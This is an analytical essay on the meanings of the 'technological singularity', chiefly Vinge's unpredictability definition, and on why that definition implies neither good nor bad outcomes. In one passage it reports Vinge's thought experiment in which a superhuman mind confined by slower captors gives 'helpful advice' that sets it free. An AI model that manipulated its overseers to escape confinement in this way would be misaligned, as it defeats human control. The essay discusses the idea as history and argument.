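# The technological singularity defined by unpredictability rather than by good or bad outcomes

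## What "singularity" has meant

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technical progress changes the world so much that the past stops being a useful guide to it. In most versions, this progress includes the creation of minds more capable than human ones. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, introduced the term in a 1983 magazine article and made it widely known with a 1993 essay. Some people use it for accelerating technological progress in general, some for a machine that makes itself more intelligent, and some, following Vinge, for the point past which people can no longer foresee events. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in circulation and noted that Vinge's 1993 essay alone uses several of them.

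### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function is undefined or stops behaving regularly, often because its value grows without bound as it approaches that point. Take 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years and T is a fixed date. One year before T the value is 1, a tenth of a year before T it is 10, and a thousandth of a year before T it is 1,000. At T the formula divides by zero and has no value. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The value goes from 1 to 2 in half a year, from 2 to 4 in a quarter, and from 4 to 8 in an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into a single year. In ordinary exponential growth the doubling time is constant, so a quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous but is still finite on any date.

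This matters because most talk of technological growth is about exponential curves, and those contain no singularity. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the usual example. To get a singularity, growth has to feed on itself more strongly than that. Sandberg discusses the equation X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the rate at which it grows and g is a positive constant. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly above 1, knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date. (With φ = 2 and g = 1, the solution is the curve 1/(T − t) again.)

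Real quantities don't become infinite. From 1960 on, several researchers fitted the world's population to a curve of the form C/(T − t), which apparently matched past data well. Sandberg (2013) recounts in *Models of Technological Singularity* that the population has not followed the curve since 1970. He does not think such a failure makes the model worthless. An infinity in a growth model probably marks a change to another kind of growth, or the point at which a factor the modeller left out begins to matter.

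Physicists treat singularities in much the same way. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives an infinite density for the centre of a black hole, and physicists generally take this as a sign that the theory fails there, not that the density is really infinite. A black hole also has an event horizon, a boundary around the centre from inside which nothing can escape, including light. Nothing becomes infinite at this boundary, and general relativity works as well there as it does elsewhere. But no signal from inside can reach an observer outside, so the horizon limits what that observer can learn.

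The idea that people cannot see past the arrival of greater minds is closer to a black hole's horizon than to the infinity inside it. An article on the blogging site Science 2.0 separates an "infinite singularity", at which something measurable such as computing speed becomes infinite, from a "horizon singularity", and remarks that physicists once confused the two features of a black hole in a similar way. Vinge's use of the word does not require anything to become infinite. The slides of Vinge (2005), *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explain it by analogy with a place where "some regularity property is lost" and, in physics, where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. The objection that nothing physical can grow to infinity, which Sandberg says has led people to ignore the whole subject, therefore does not apply to this use of the word.

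Another, older use of the term centres on prediction. According to Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points". His example was a rock balanced on a mountainside, where an imperceptible difference decides which of two valleys it ends up in. Prediction fails at such a point because the causes are too small to notice, so the future can be hard to foresee for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence.

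### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

The first known use of "singularity" about technology is secondhand. It appears in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of the mathematician that his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) published the year after his death. Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Both seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life as we know it could not continue. The wording is Ulam's summary, and it doesn't make clear which of the two men supplied the idea.

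The sentence contains no reference to thinking machines and no claim about prediction. Someone could in principle foresee, in some detail, a world in which human affairs do not go on as before. The phrase "essential singularity" may be no more than a mathematician's choice of words, though its technical meaning would suit the idea of unpredictability. Close to such a point, a function of complex numbers comes as near as you like to every possible value. On the next page Ulam writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", the procedure by which mathematicians extend a function beyond the region where they first knew it. Singularities obstruct that procedure, but Ulam does not connect the two remarks.

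I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, brought machines into the idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good concluded that this would cause an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Wood (2023) reports in *The Singularity* that Good had told an audience at IBM much the same thing in 1959, adding that the change from no very good machines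 to a great many exceedingly good ones would take very little time.

This argument is incomplete, because a machine that can design a better one might improve on itself only slightly or slowly. If each generation gains half as much as the one before it, the total gain never exceeds twice the first, however many generations follow. Whether there is an explosion depends on the size and speed of the steps, which the definition of the machine does not specify.

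Good was concerned more with power and speed than with foresight. In the paper's abstract, though, he wrote that ultraintelligent machines will design the later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He did expect the first ultraintelligent machine to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry.

People now usually call a mind of this sort a superintelligence, meaning one that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) defined it in almost these terms in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, published in a futures journal the next year, and expressly included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A machine that only plays chess or only proves theorems does not qualify, however far it surpasses people. The definition does not specify what the mind is made of, so it could be one computer,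 a network of them, or cultured brain tissue.

### Three schools of thought

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for all of these ideas, often in the same article. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, tried to separate them in a 2007 post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit he founded. The post describes three schools and gives each a core claim and a much bolder "strong claim".

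Accelerating change is the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technology helps produce more technology, so change speeds up, and people are wrong to expect only about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong claim is that this growth also follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so a careful forecaster can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. According to LessWrong, Kurzweil predicts that the singularity itself will occur in 2045.

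Yudkowsky names only Vinge as an advocate of the event horizon school. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technical progress so far, but technology is about to improve on those brains, through artificial intelligence or direct links between brains and computers, making the future stranger in kind than most science fiction. The strong claim is that you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it will do, so the future after such minds exist is "absolutely unpredictable". Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it would move, you would have to play chess at its level.

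The intelligence explosion is Good's version of the singularity and also Yudkowsky's own. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The outcome depends on that average. At 0.9, a first improvement leads to about ten improvements in all, counting itself, and then the process dies out. At 1.1, the process keeps growing until something else stops it, such as the limits of physics, and by then progress would be running at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

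The core claims are broadly compatible. Accelerating technology could produce smarter minds, those minds could start a loop of self-improvement, and the outcome could well be very strange. The strong claims, however, contradict one another. Yudkowsky imagines somebody who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. If the strong event horizon claim is true, nobody can make such a forecast, because it would require predicting what a mind smarter than the forecaster's will do. If the strong intelligence explosion claim is true, the forecast is wrong, because progress will have outpaced the old curve.

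Vinge's strong claim conflicts with the view of those who follow Good, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. Anyone who says that the ascent will be rapid and will reach superintelligence before it meets physical limits has predicted something about the time after smarter-than-human minds appear. If that time is absolutely unpredictable, there is no basis for the prediction. Someone who believes in the intelligence explosion can consistently think that most of what follows will be obscure to us, but not that all of it will be.

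### Why the choice of definition matters

In the 1990s, Sandberg had sorted the meanings of "singularity" into transcension, inflection point and prediction horizon. Transcension means that humanity turns into something more than human and unknowable to us. The prediction horizon is the date after which we cannot predict or understand much of what happens. The two look similar and people confuse them, but transcension is a claim about what the world becomes, while a prediction horizon is a limit on what forecasters can know. Forecasters could reach that limit without transcension taking place.

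The inflection-point definition assumes that progress follows an S-shaped curve. Sandberg's 2009 paper writes this as X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is what is known, K is everything there is to know, and r sets the pace. Growth is slow at the start, when there is little to build on, and near the end, when little remains to find. It is fastest when X is half of K. According to Transhuman Page's *The Singularity*, the FAQ of the Extropians, a transhumanist group, called that moment of fastest progress the "singularity". A singularity in this sense could already have happened. Sandberg's 2013 chapter cites D. J. LePoire's attempt to fit such curves to the history of physics, which put the midpoint at 1925. Yudkowsky objects that the Extropians offered only a definition, with no premises or conclusion that anyone could dispute.

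Probably the clearest division comes from Bostrom, who separated three claims in a 1998 exchange about Vinge's idea: verticality (technological progress becomes extremely fast), superintelligence (minds far beyond ours come into existence) and unpredictability (knowledge of the world afterwards is impossible to get, not merely scarce). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all were part of the definition. If progress became extremely fast and superintelligence arrived but the future stayed predictable, it is therefore unclear whether there would have been no singularity, or whether there would have been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature.

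Bostrom called the choice of definition a purely verbal question, though one worth settling so that people do not talk past each other. It is a verbal question, but the answer changes what people have to prove. If "singularity" means the arrival of superintelligence, then "the future after the singularity is unpredictable" is a substantial claim that could be false and needs an argument. If unpredictability is part of the definition, that sentence is true by definition, and the claim that needs an argument is that superintelligence would bring about a singularity at all. Someone who uses the second definition cannot then treat the unpredictability as a discovery. Bostrom, who doubted the unpredictability, thought it unfortunate that people had built it into the word and said that it tends to create "a mental block".

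The choice of definition also affects what could count as evidence. Sandberg points out in his chapter that long runs of historical growth data can probably neither support nor undermine the idea of a prediction horizon, because it does not depend on an existing trend. Much of the public argument about the singularity is nonetheless about growth curves. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that we are now in the singularity, he described it as one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. That is a claim about accelerating change, and it could be true even if forecasters can still make predictions as before.

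From here on, "singularity" means the point beyond which people cannot foresee events because minds more capable than theirs are shaping them. Yudkowsky's post describes this as the original sense, and this report will call it the unpredictability definition. The cause of the unpredictability is part of the definition. Maxwell's rock also has a prediction horizon, a time beyond which a given predictor can no longer make useful forecasts, but nobody would call the rock a singularity in Vinge's sense.

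## Vinge's definition and what it says cannot be predicted

Vinge described the singularity in print several times between 1983 and 1998, and his wording changed. In 1995 he called everything beyond it "completely unknowable". In 1998 he was sure only that progress would be harder to understand than in the past. These claims differ enough that an argument for one may not support the other.

### A problem for science fiction writers

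In a 2001 interview with the science fiction magazine Locus, Vinge recalled that the idea occurred to him on a scientific panel in 1982. He reasoned that if people ever made a machine with human-level intelligence, things would soon be very different, and they would be "in some sense unknowable" because "the creative impetus would not be from us". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the interview in its *Singularity* entry, along with a passage from Vinge's January 1983 column in the magazine Omni.

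In the column, Vinge predicts that we will soon create intelligences greater than our own. He says history will then reach a singularity, which he compares to the centre of a black hole because nobody can see into it, and that what follows will be "far beyond our understanding". He sees a sign of this in science fiction, where writers can no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, they have to put a nuclear war in between so that the world stays intelligible.

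Vinge and von Neumann differ over the cause of the unpredictability. In the Locus interview, Vinge interprets von Neumann as meaning that technology would become so advanced that the situation was unknowable, though Ulam's one-sentence account of the conversation doesn't say that much. For Vinge, the fundamental reason is that technology creates something smarter than people. A century of very rapid progress driven by humans would not be a singularity in his sense, however surprising it was.

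Vinge had met the problem much earlier, as a writer. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in 1966, is about a chimpanzee with artificially amplified intelligence. The important story would have been a sequel about the first amplified human, but Vinge never wrote it, according to his notes in the collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, which the wiki page *Vinge law* reproduces. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep their superhuman characters offstage, or show them only as children, in disguise or senile. He had hoped for a different conclusion. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, quotes him from the same book as having "wanted interstellar empires" and found that unbridled optimism had "inescapable consequences".

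Vinge's notes describe the singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". This is fairly modest by itself, since a forecaster whose old trend line fails can look for a better model. But the version in Vinge's novels, quoted in Stewart Brand's *The Singularity* (1999), adds that the new models "are beyond our intelligence". Vinge makes the same point in the notes when he writes that Mark Twain could predict television but a dog never could. The dog lacks the ability to make such a prediction, not just the information that Twain lacked.

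Sullivan (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, a message to the Extropians' email list, pointed out that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998. Science fiction writers get the future wrong all the time without harm, and are in trouble only when they cannot project it at all. Sullivan therefore took Vinge's worry to be that people will be unable to imagine the possibilities, which is much worse than picking the wrong one. That seems a fair reading of the early texts. But writing a story requires far more than making a forecast, because the author has to supply what a character thinks and says, sentence by sentence. Campbell's letter is therefore decent evidence that people cannot portray a superintelligence from the inside, but poor evidence that they can forecast nothing about one.

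### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge (1993) gave the idea its fullest statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He defines the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that writers of technically careful science fiction had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations led to "the unknowable ... soon".

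The paper's main support for this is an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. People can try out possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines could run such mental experiments much faster still, and Vinge expects the resulting gap to be as wide as the one between people and the lower animals. Strictly, this argument is about the size and speed of the change. Vinge (2010) makes the link to prediction explicit in the notes for a talk, where he remarks that the rise of humankind was unknowable for the animals that preceded it.

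Not every mind that outperforms people would differ from them in this way. Vinge distinguishes two cases while arguing that nobody could safely lock up a superhuman machine. He imagines you confined to your house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do, so that a year of your thinking takes about 32 seconds of their time. Over some years of your time, he says, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set you free. Vinge calls a mind of this sort, human in kind but faster, weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in more than speed, though he finds it hard to say precisely how. To illustrate, he imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He evidently expects not, but allows that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired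 the mind first.

A forecaster facing weak superhumanity mainly lacks time, because a person could take every step that the fast mind takes. Three weeks at a million times human speed contain about 57,000 years of thought. Nobody outside could keep up, but people with the records and enough patience might work through parts of it afterwards. If the dog comparison carries over to strong superhumanity, no amount of patience would be enough. *Vinge law* reports that the novelist Larry Niven observed a similar difference in fiction. A character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, but superhumanly intelligent characters remain very hard to write. The dog comparison assumes that there is as much room above human intelligence as there is between dogs and people, and imagining a dog's mind sped up doesn't show that this is true.

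In a message in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) writes that human minds copied into computers and sped up would be only weakly superhuman. They "would not become much greater within themselves", although people outside would still face a kind of superhumanity.

Vinge's 1993 paper says that most speculation about superintelligence seems to assume the weak kind, and that thinking about the strong kind would give "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world". Vinge then makes some guesses of his own, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing beyond the singularity can be predicted. He expects that strongly superhuman minds will probably communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, that parts of a self may be copied and merged, and that there will still be plenty of work for automation with roughly human ability.

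### From "completely unknowable" to "less understandable"

Vinge's most extreme wording comes from a Wired interview, *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), in which he describes his vision as "very narrow" compared with the apocalyptic ones in circulation. He says that if we make machines as smart as humans, smarter ones will soon follow, and that will be the end of the human era. He calls this a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

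Read literally, that remark is the strong claim that people can know nothing useful about the world after superintelligence. Yudkowsky's "strong claim" for the event horizon school is very close to it. The weak claim is that this world is partly knowable, but harder to understand in advance than past changes were. A single piece of useful knowledge is enough to refute the strong claim, but no amount refutes the weak claim as long as earlier changes were easier to understand in advance. If Sullivan is right about 1798 and 1898, people did not understand earlier changes very well before they came, so the weak claim implies that they can understand the coming change even less.

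Vinge does not seem to have held the strong claim consistently even in 1995. In the same interview he suggests that the singularity may explain Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other intelligent life, because other civilisations may have become so weird that there is no way to interact with them. This is a guess about what happens after a singularity. If everything beyond that point were completely unknowable, we would have no more reason to expect silence than to expect signals.

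In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' list. In his reply, Vinge noted that most critics had previously doubted that human-level machines were possible, but now they most often objected to the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

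Vinge reduced his position to two points, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second point is the weak claim, which he called "still very credible". Hanson had argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He gave some reasons for his contrary intuition, then apologised because several depended on assumptions about what superhumanity would be like, particularly analogies with distributed systems, in which many computers share a task. This is awkward for defenders of the strong claim, because they have to assume something about superhuman minds to argue that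 those minds are unknowable.

Vinge wrote that his intuition still led him to support the strong claim, although a more "level-headed view" had become increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. On that view, a superhuman mind might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People are conscious of only a very small part of what goes on in their heads. A superhuman's conscious thought might be no deeper than ours, while its unconscious processes coordinated vastly more information.

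Hanson had also asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for analysing the world after the singularity. Vinge answered that he enjoyed such speculation himself, and that in a soft takeoff, meaning a transition that takes years rather than hours or days, it would be "a matter of life and death that we do so". He must therefore have thought that people could learn at least something useful about what comes after. A 1996 essay that he attached to the reply likewise describes the post-human era as in a sense "beyond human knowing", but adds in the next sentence that "we see hints".

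In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) welcomed the concession, writing on 7 September that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that he did not literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge for some reason still liked the word. The new description was hard to object to, so Hanson disputed the timing instead. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that a billion years of further progress could produce minds and a world that are very hard for us to envision now. But Vinge expected superhuman machines within a few decades and the transformation within a few years after that. Hanson thought this was the radical part and that Vinge had not argued for it properly. Vinge's case seemed to him to rest on the idea that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster, but progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster.

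Nine days later Vinge restated his two points and added that they left the form of the post-human environment "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson conceded ("O.K. Uncle") and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. This is a little unfair, because some big changes are easy to understand in advance (a new dam will flood the valley behind it) and Vinge was claiming that this one is not. But he had not offered a way to measure how understandable a change is, so the weak claim is difficult to test.

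Vinge varied in how strongly he worded the claim of unpredictability. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, made the weaker claim that what comes after the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier advances. Two years later, Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, returned to the stronger claim that events would be "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

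### What is unpredictable, to whom and in how much detail

Both claims leave unclear whether people will be unable to predict a superintelligence's next action, the technologies it will invent, its goals, or the resulting state of the world. Vinge writes mostly about technologies and the state of the world, and much less about goals. Someone may be able to predict one of these but not another. A shareholder may know that a drug company wants profits without knowing which drugs it will discover. A chemist may know about a drug in development without knowing whether the company means to sell it or only to keep it from a rival. Similarly, we can predict that a stadium will be empty an hour after a football match without knowing which way each spectator will walk.

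Whether an event counts as a singularity under this definition also depends on who is predicting it. Vinge usually has in mind an unenhanced human who makes the forecast before superintelligence exists. On 19 September 1998, he agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly see the singularity as a horizon, which keeps its distance as you advance. He still preferred "singularity", partly because he thought the change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and partly because talk of a horizon assumes that the same person is still there to look at it. An embryo grows into a child, but the change is so great that it would be odd to say the embryo had reached its old horizon. In the 2010 notes, he also mentions the hope of some enthusiasts that, for people who keep getting smarter, the singularity might be as easy to navigate as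 past technological revolutions. The same event could then be a singularity for some people and not for others.

The strong claim has to rule out all useful knowledge of the world after the singularity, even if it is very coarse. We know that seven will still be a prime number, but that is useless for planning. Knowing some of the limits on superhumans would be more useful. In his 1998 reply to Sullivan, Vinge said he did not expect them to compute effectively with infinite numbers or to figure out first causes. If mathematics binds them as it binds us, they will be unable to read a message encrypted with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused, unless they get the key. A person with a secret to keep could use that fact, so knowing it would contradict the strong claim, even though it reveals little about such a world.

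Finally, a prediction may be impossible in principle or only in practice. Vinge's word "intrinsically" suggests that he meant impossible in principle. Sullivan argued that it is impossible only in practice, because all general-purpose computers can compute the same things, given enough memory. If a computer can run a superintelligence, then a person with enough time and paper could carry out the same computation by hand. As Sullivan put it, "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." The person might understand the superintelligence too late for this to be useful, as when an old processor tries to crack codes that a much newer one changes every day.

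If an ordinary computer can run a superintelligence, Sullivan's argument is a good objection to the idea that such a machine must be beyond us in principle. It is little help to forecasters, because a forecast has to come before the event, and there is no program to work through until somebody has built a superintelligence. At least for details, this practical limit on prediction could be as severe as a limit in principle.

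### Incomprehensible, uncontrollable, fast or random

Vinge's descriptions of the singularity combine unpredictability with several other properties, any of which can occur without the rest. Unpredictability can be harmless. For example, someone who hires a good architect cannot predict the design, but can understand the plans once they are drawn and send them back. The work takes months, and the architect makes every choice deliberately.

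Something can be predictable even if no one understands it. An old payroll program can be so tangled that no programmer can explain it, yet still pay the right people the right amounts every month. The Omni column's description of a world "far beyond our understanding" and the 1998 phrase "less understandable" are both primarily about comprehension. They leave open what people could predict without understanding it.

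An event can be predictable and still beyond anyone's control. Astronomers understand eclipses thoroughly and can predict them centuries ahead, but nobody can stop one. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More quotes Vinge as saying that after the singularity the human race will no longer be at centre stage, because other intelligences will drive the world. That is a claim about control, as is the phrase "beyond any hope of control" in the 1993 paper. Vinge's argument about the locked house even depends on a prediction. He thinks confinement would fail because he is confident that a fast enough mind will talk its way out.

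Speed is not part of the definition, and a singularity that took decades to arrive could still qualify. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the change might come "in the blink of an eye", but his 1998 list of possibilities includes a soft takeoff as well as a hard one. Speed makes prediction harder in practice because it leaves less time to work anything out, but a fast event can still be predictable, as when a camera shutter opens for the thousandth of a second the photographer set.

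Randomness is perhaps the easiest of these to confuse with unpredictability, since nobody can predict a single spin of a fair roulette wheel. But the casino can predict its long-run winnings quite accurately. On a wheel with 37 numbers, 18 of them red, it wins a one-dollar bet on red 19 times out of 37 on average. A million such bets should bring in about $27,000, and the total will usually fall within $2,000 of that. The wheel is also slow and easy to understand, and the casino can close the table at any time.

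A superintelligence could follow fixed rules, with no element of chance, and still be impossible for us to forecast. Vinge did expect some randomness in very large computer systems, and thought they might develop an "animal unpredictability". In the 1998 reply, he argued that people would be right to trust their lives to such systems, because at that size they would probably be more reliable than conventional ones. He cited Lassie, the collie who rescues people in films and on television, as a precedent.

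## Why the definition says nothing about good or bad

Many people think of the singularity as a great benefit or a great harm, but the unpredictability definition includes neither. It is neutral only if the things that fit it can differ in value. Avoiding words like "wonderful" or "terrible" isn't enough. A doctor can define a heart attack without such words, as damage to the heart muscle from a loss of blood supply, but every heart attack is still bad for the patient.

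### The same program as partner and opponent

In 1993 Vinge suggested that chess tournaments admit teams of a person and a computer. Programs could already beat almost all human players, and he wondered how much work had been done on how a person could use that strength.

Suppose a club holds a weekend chess tournament with a program far stronger than any human. The program plays for your team on Saturday and for your opponents on Sunday. You try to guess each of its moves in advance, and on Saturday you get 12 out of 40 right. You should expect about the same score on Sunday, because neither the program nor your knowledge of chess has changed. But if each match is for $500, you will probably win $500 on Saturday and lose it on Sunday.

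Suppose two friends who are equally good at chess watch a program play a grandmaster, and one has bet on the program and the other on the grandmaster. They are equally bad at predicting the program's moves, yet one wins money and the other loses it. How well they can predict the moves depends on how their ability compares with the program's, while whether they welcome the result depends on whether the program's aim suits their interests.

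Both friends can be fairly sure who will win, even though they can't foresee the moves. If a second, equally strong program replaced the grandmaster, nobody could predict even the winner, but a win for either side would still be good for one friend and bad for the other.

Predictable and unpredictable events can each be good or bad. A filling predictably stops a toothache, and a house on an eroding cliff will predictably fall into the sea. In 1928 Alexander Fleming came back from holiday to find that a mould had killed bacteria in one of his dishes, a piece of luck that led to penicillin. Nobody had forecast the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, which killed more than 200,000 people.

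The same four combinations are possible when the minds at work are more capable than ours. A superintelligence might deflect an asteroid along a course that it had published beforehand, then shut down as promised, which would be both predictable and good. In the 1998 exchange about Vinge's idea, Bostrom imagined one whose only purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. Anyone who knew its goal could predict the resulting world quite well, and it would be a terrible one. (To the extent that people could foresee such a disaster, it would not be a singularity in the sense used here.)

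Vinge's 1993 paper describes an unpredictable but good world in which a willing servant with a thousand times our abilities grants every safe wish. The result would be "a new universe we never really understood, but filled with benevolent gods". A universe we understood just as little could also have cruel gods.

Predictability and value are logically independent, so you cannot deduce either one from the other. They could still be correlated, just as tall people weigh more on average even though being tall doesn't imply being heavy. Unpredictable changes may turn out badly more often than predictable ones, but we would need evidence to show that. Whether ignorance itself gives us a reason to expect good or bad outcomes is a separate question.

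### Vinge on good and evil

Vinge gave two reasons for separating the singularity from the question of whether it would be good or bad, one in his 1993 paper and a simpler one in 1998. Parts of the 1993 paper still read like a warning. Its subtitle is *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, and in the abstract he states that the human era will end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrives.

Vinge's reason in 1998 was that the definition leaves open what form the world takes after the singularity. Whether that world is good or bad depends on what it contains, and the definition specifies almost nothing about that. In a reply to the novelist David Brin, who had listed a singularity and self-destruction as separate scenarios, Vinge called his own version "a limited notion" and wrote that, unfortunately, "it does not preclude side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". It also doesn't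 preclude immortality for everyone.

Vinge gives his 1993 reason for leaving good and bad out of the definition after a long comparison of the worst and best outcomes he could imagine. Extinction is one possibility, but perhaps not the scariest. Superhuman minds might still use components of roughly human ability, much as people use animals. Some of these components might be very like humans, except for a devotion to one task that "would put them in a mental hospital in our era", and they might be the closest thing to humans left.

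Vinge was troubled even by the best case, in which people become their own successors, treat those who stay unaltered kindly, and live as long as they like. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person", and one that did grow might have little fellow feeling for the person it had once been.

Vinge wrote that the post-human world fits our happiest dreams from one angle and is a lot like the worst case from another. He asked which view is valid and answered that this world would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame is based on the idea of "isolated, immutable minds" with only narrow channels between them.

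The 1993 claim is much bolder than the 1998 one, because it allows that the outcome may be neither good nor bad, rather than only leaving open which it will be. It also needs more support, because it depends on predictions that minds will merge, copy themselves and change size. Somebody who holds the strong claim is not entitled to make those predictions. If superhuman minds turned out to be as separate and lasting as ours, the 1993 reason would fail, but the 1998 one would be unaffected.

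If the predictions are right, guilt, murder and fair shares will be difficult to make sense of, because these ideas depend on minds being separate and lasting. Suppose a mind splits into two copies, one copy commits fraud, and the two then merge again. It isn't clear whether anyone may punish the merged mind, since half of it did nothing wrong. Or suppose a mind runs a thousand copies of itself for an afternoon and then combines their memories into one. It isn't clear whether anybody has died, or whether the mind should have had one vote or a thousand while the copies were running.

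Other moral ideas need much less. Agony is bad even if we cannot tell whether one mind is suffering or six, though we may then be unable to say how bad the total is. People also have some practice with agents that merge and divide. When two companies merge, for example, the new one normally takes over the debts of both, so creditors don't lose out just because of the merger. Vinge himself used companies as a model in the 1996 essay that he attached to his 1998 reply. He evidently thought value judgements would make sense in a world of minds with weak boundaries, since he judged that such a world would still be frightening but "need not be a cruel world".

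The old frame of good and evil would also still apply to anyone who had not changed. Vinge's best case includes unaltered people, whose minds would be as separate and lasting as ours are now. If superhuman minds killed them all, it would be a mass killing in the ordinary sense, even if the idea of a self no longer applied to the killers.

Just after the sentence about good and evil, Vinge wrote that some notions of ethics would apply after the singularity. He saw a glimmer of one in a rule he remembered as I. J. Good's: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Another might be a rule that distinguished self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Presumably, two minds that shared nearly every thought would count more or less as one, while two that only talked would count as two. The passage is therefore good evidence that some of our moral concepts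 would be hard to apply, but weak evidence that value judgements would fail altogether.

His practical advice also assumes that some outcomes are better than others. He thought people could not prevent the singularity but could set its initial conditions so that things happened in ways "less inimical than others", though he admitted that, as with starting an avalanche, the right nudge might not be obvious. In 1998 he wrote that he hoped for a slow transition, which would be "ever so much safer", although that same year he rated a very hard takeoff as the most likely scenario. He most feared a hard takeoff during an arms race. Two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win permanently, might take enormous risks in the last few hours, and he said this "might be a real extinction event".

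### Accounts that include a verdict

Ray Kurzweil is probably the best-known source of the hopeful view, but his definition is worded neutrally. In a chapter defending his view, he calls the singularity a period of technological change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". A nuclear war could also transform human life irreversibly. The hope comes from his forecasts of what the transformation will involve. In a Q&A about his 2005 book, he expects tiny robots in our bodies and surroundings to overcome pollution and poverty and greatly lengthen our lives.

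Reviewers took Kurzweil's book as good news. Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity Is Near* quotes one who calls it a "utopian vision". It also quotes Kevin Kelly, who interviewed Vinge at Wired and wrote that the claims, if true, would mean the end of the world as we know it "and the beginning of utopia". Kurzweil's later book is just as hopeful. In a passage Smith quotes on a Times of Israel blog, Kurzweil predicts that in 2045 humanity will be "freed from the enclosure of our skulls", and the word "freed" presents the change as good.

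Kurzweil doesn't think a good outcome is certain. When the questioner remarks that his view sounds utopian, he calls technology a "double edged sword" and warns that a terrorist could make a deadly virus with the same genetic tools that are used to fight cancer. He still opposes giving such technologies up, partly because he thinks a ban would drive the work underground and keep the tools from the scientists who could build defences.

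Some of Kurzweil's confidence seems to be much older than his forecasts. In the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls the adventure stories he read at the age of eight, in which a clever idea always saved the day. He says he is still convinced that for every predicament there is an idea that will let us prevail, and that we can find it. This is a belief about human problem-solving, and the meaning of "singularity" neither supports nor undermines it.

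Kurzweil's optimism also requires that people can foresee something about life after the singularity. He compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole and notes that physicists have drawn conclusions about black holes without having been inside one. He argues that we can reason about life after the singularity in the same way. If nothing about that life could be foreseen, he would have no basis for expecting it to be free of poverty.

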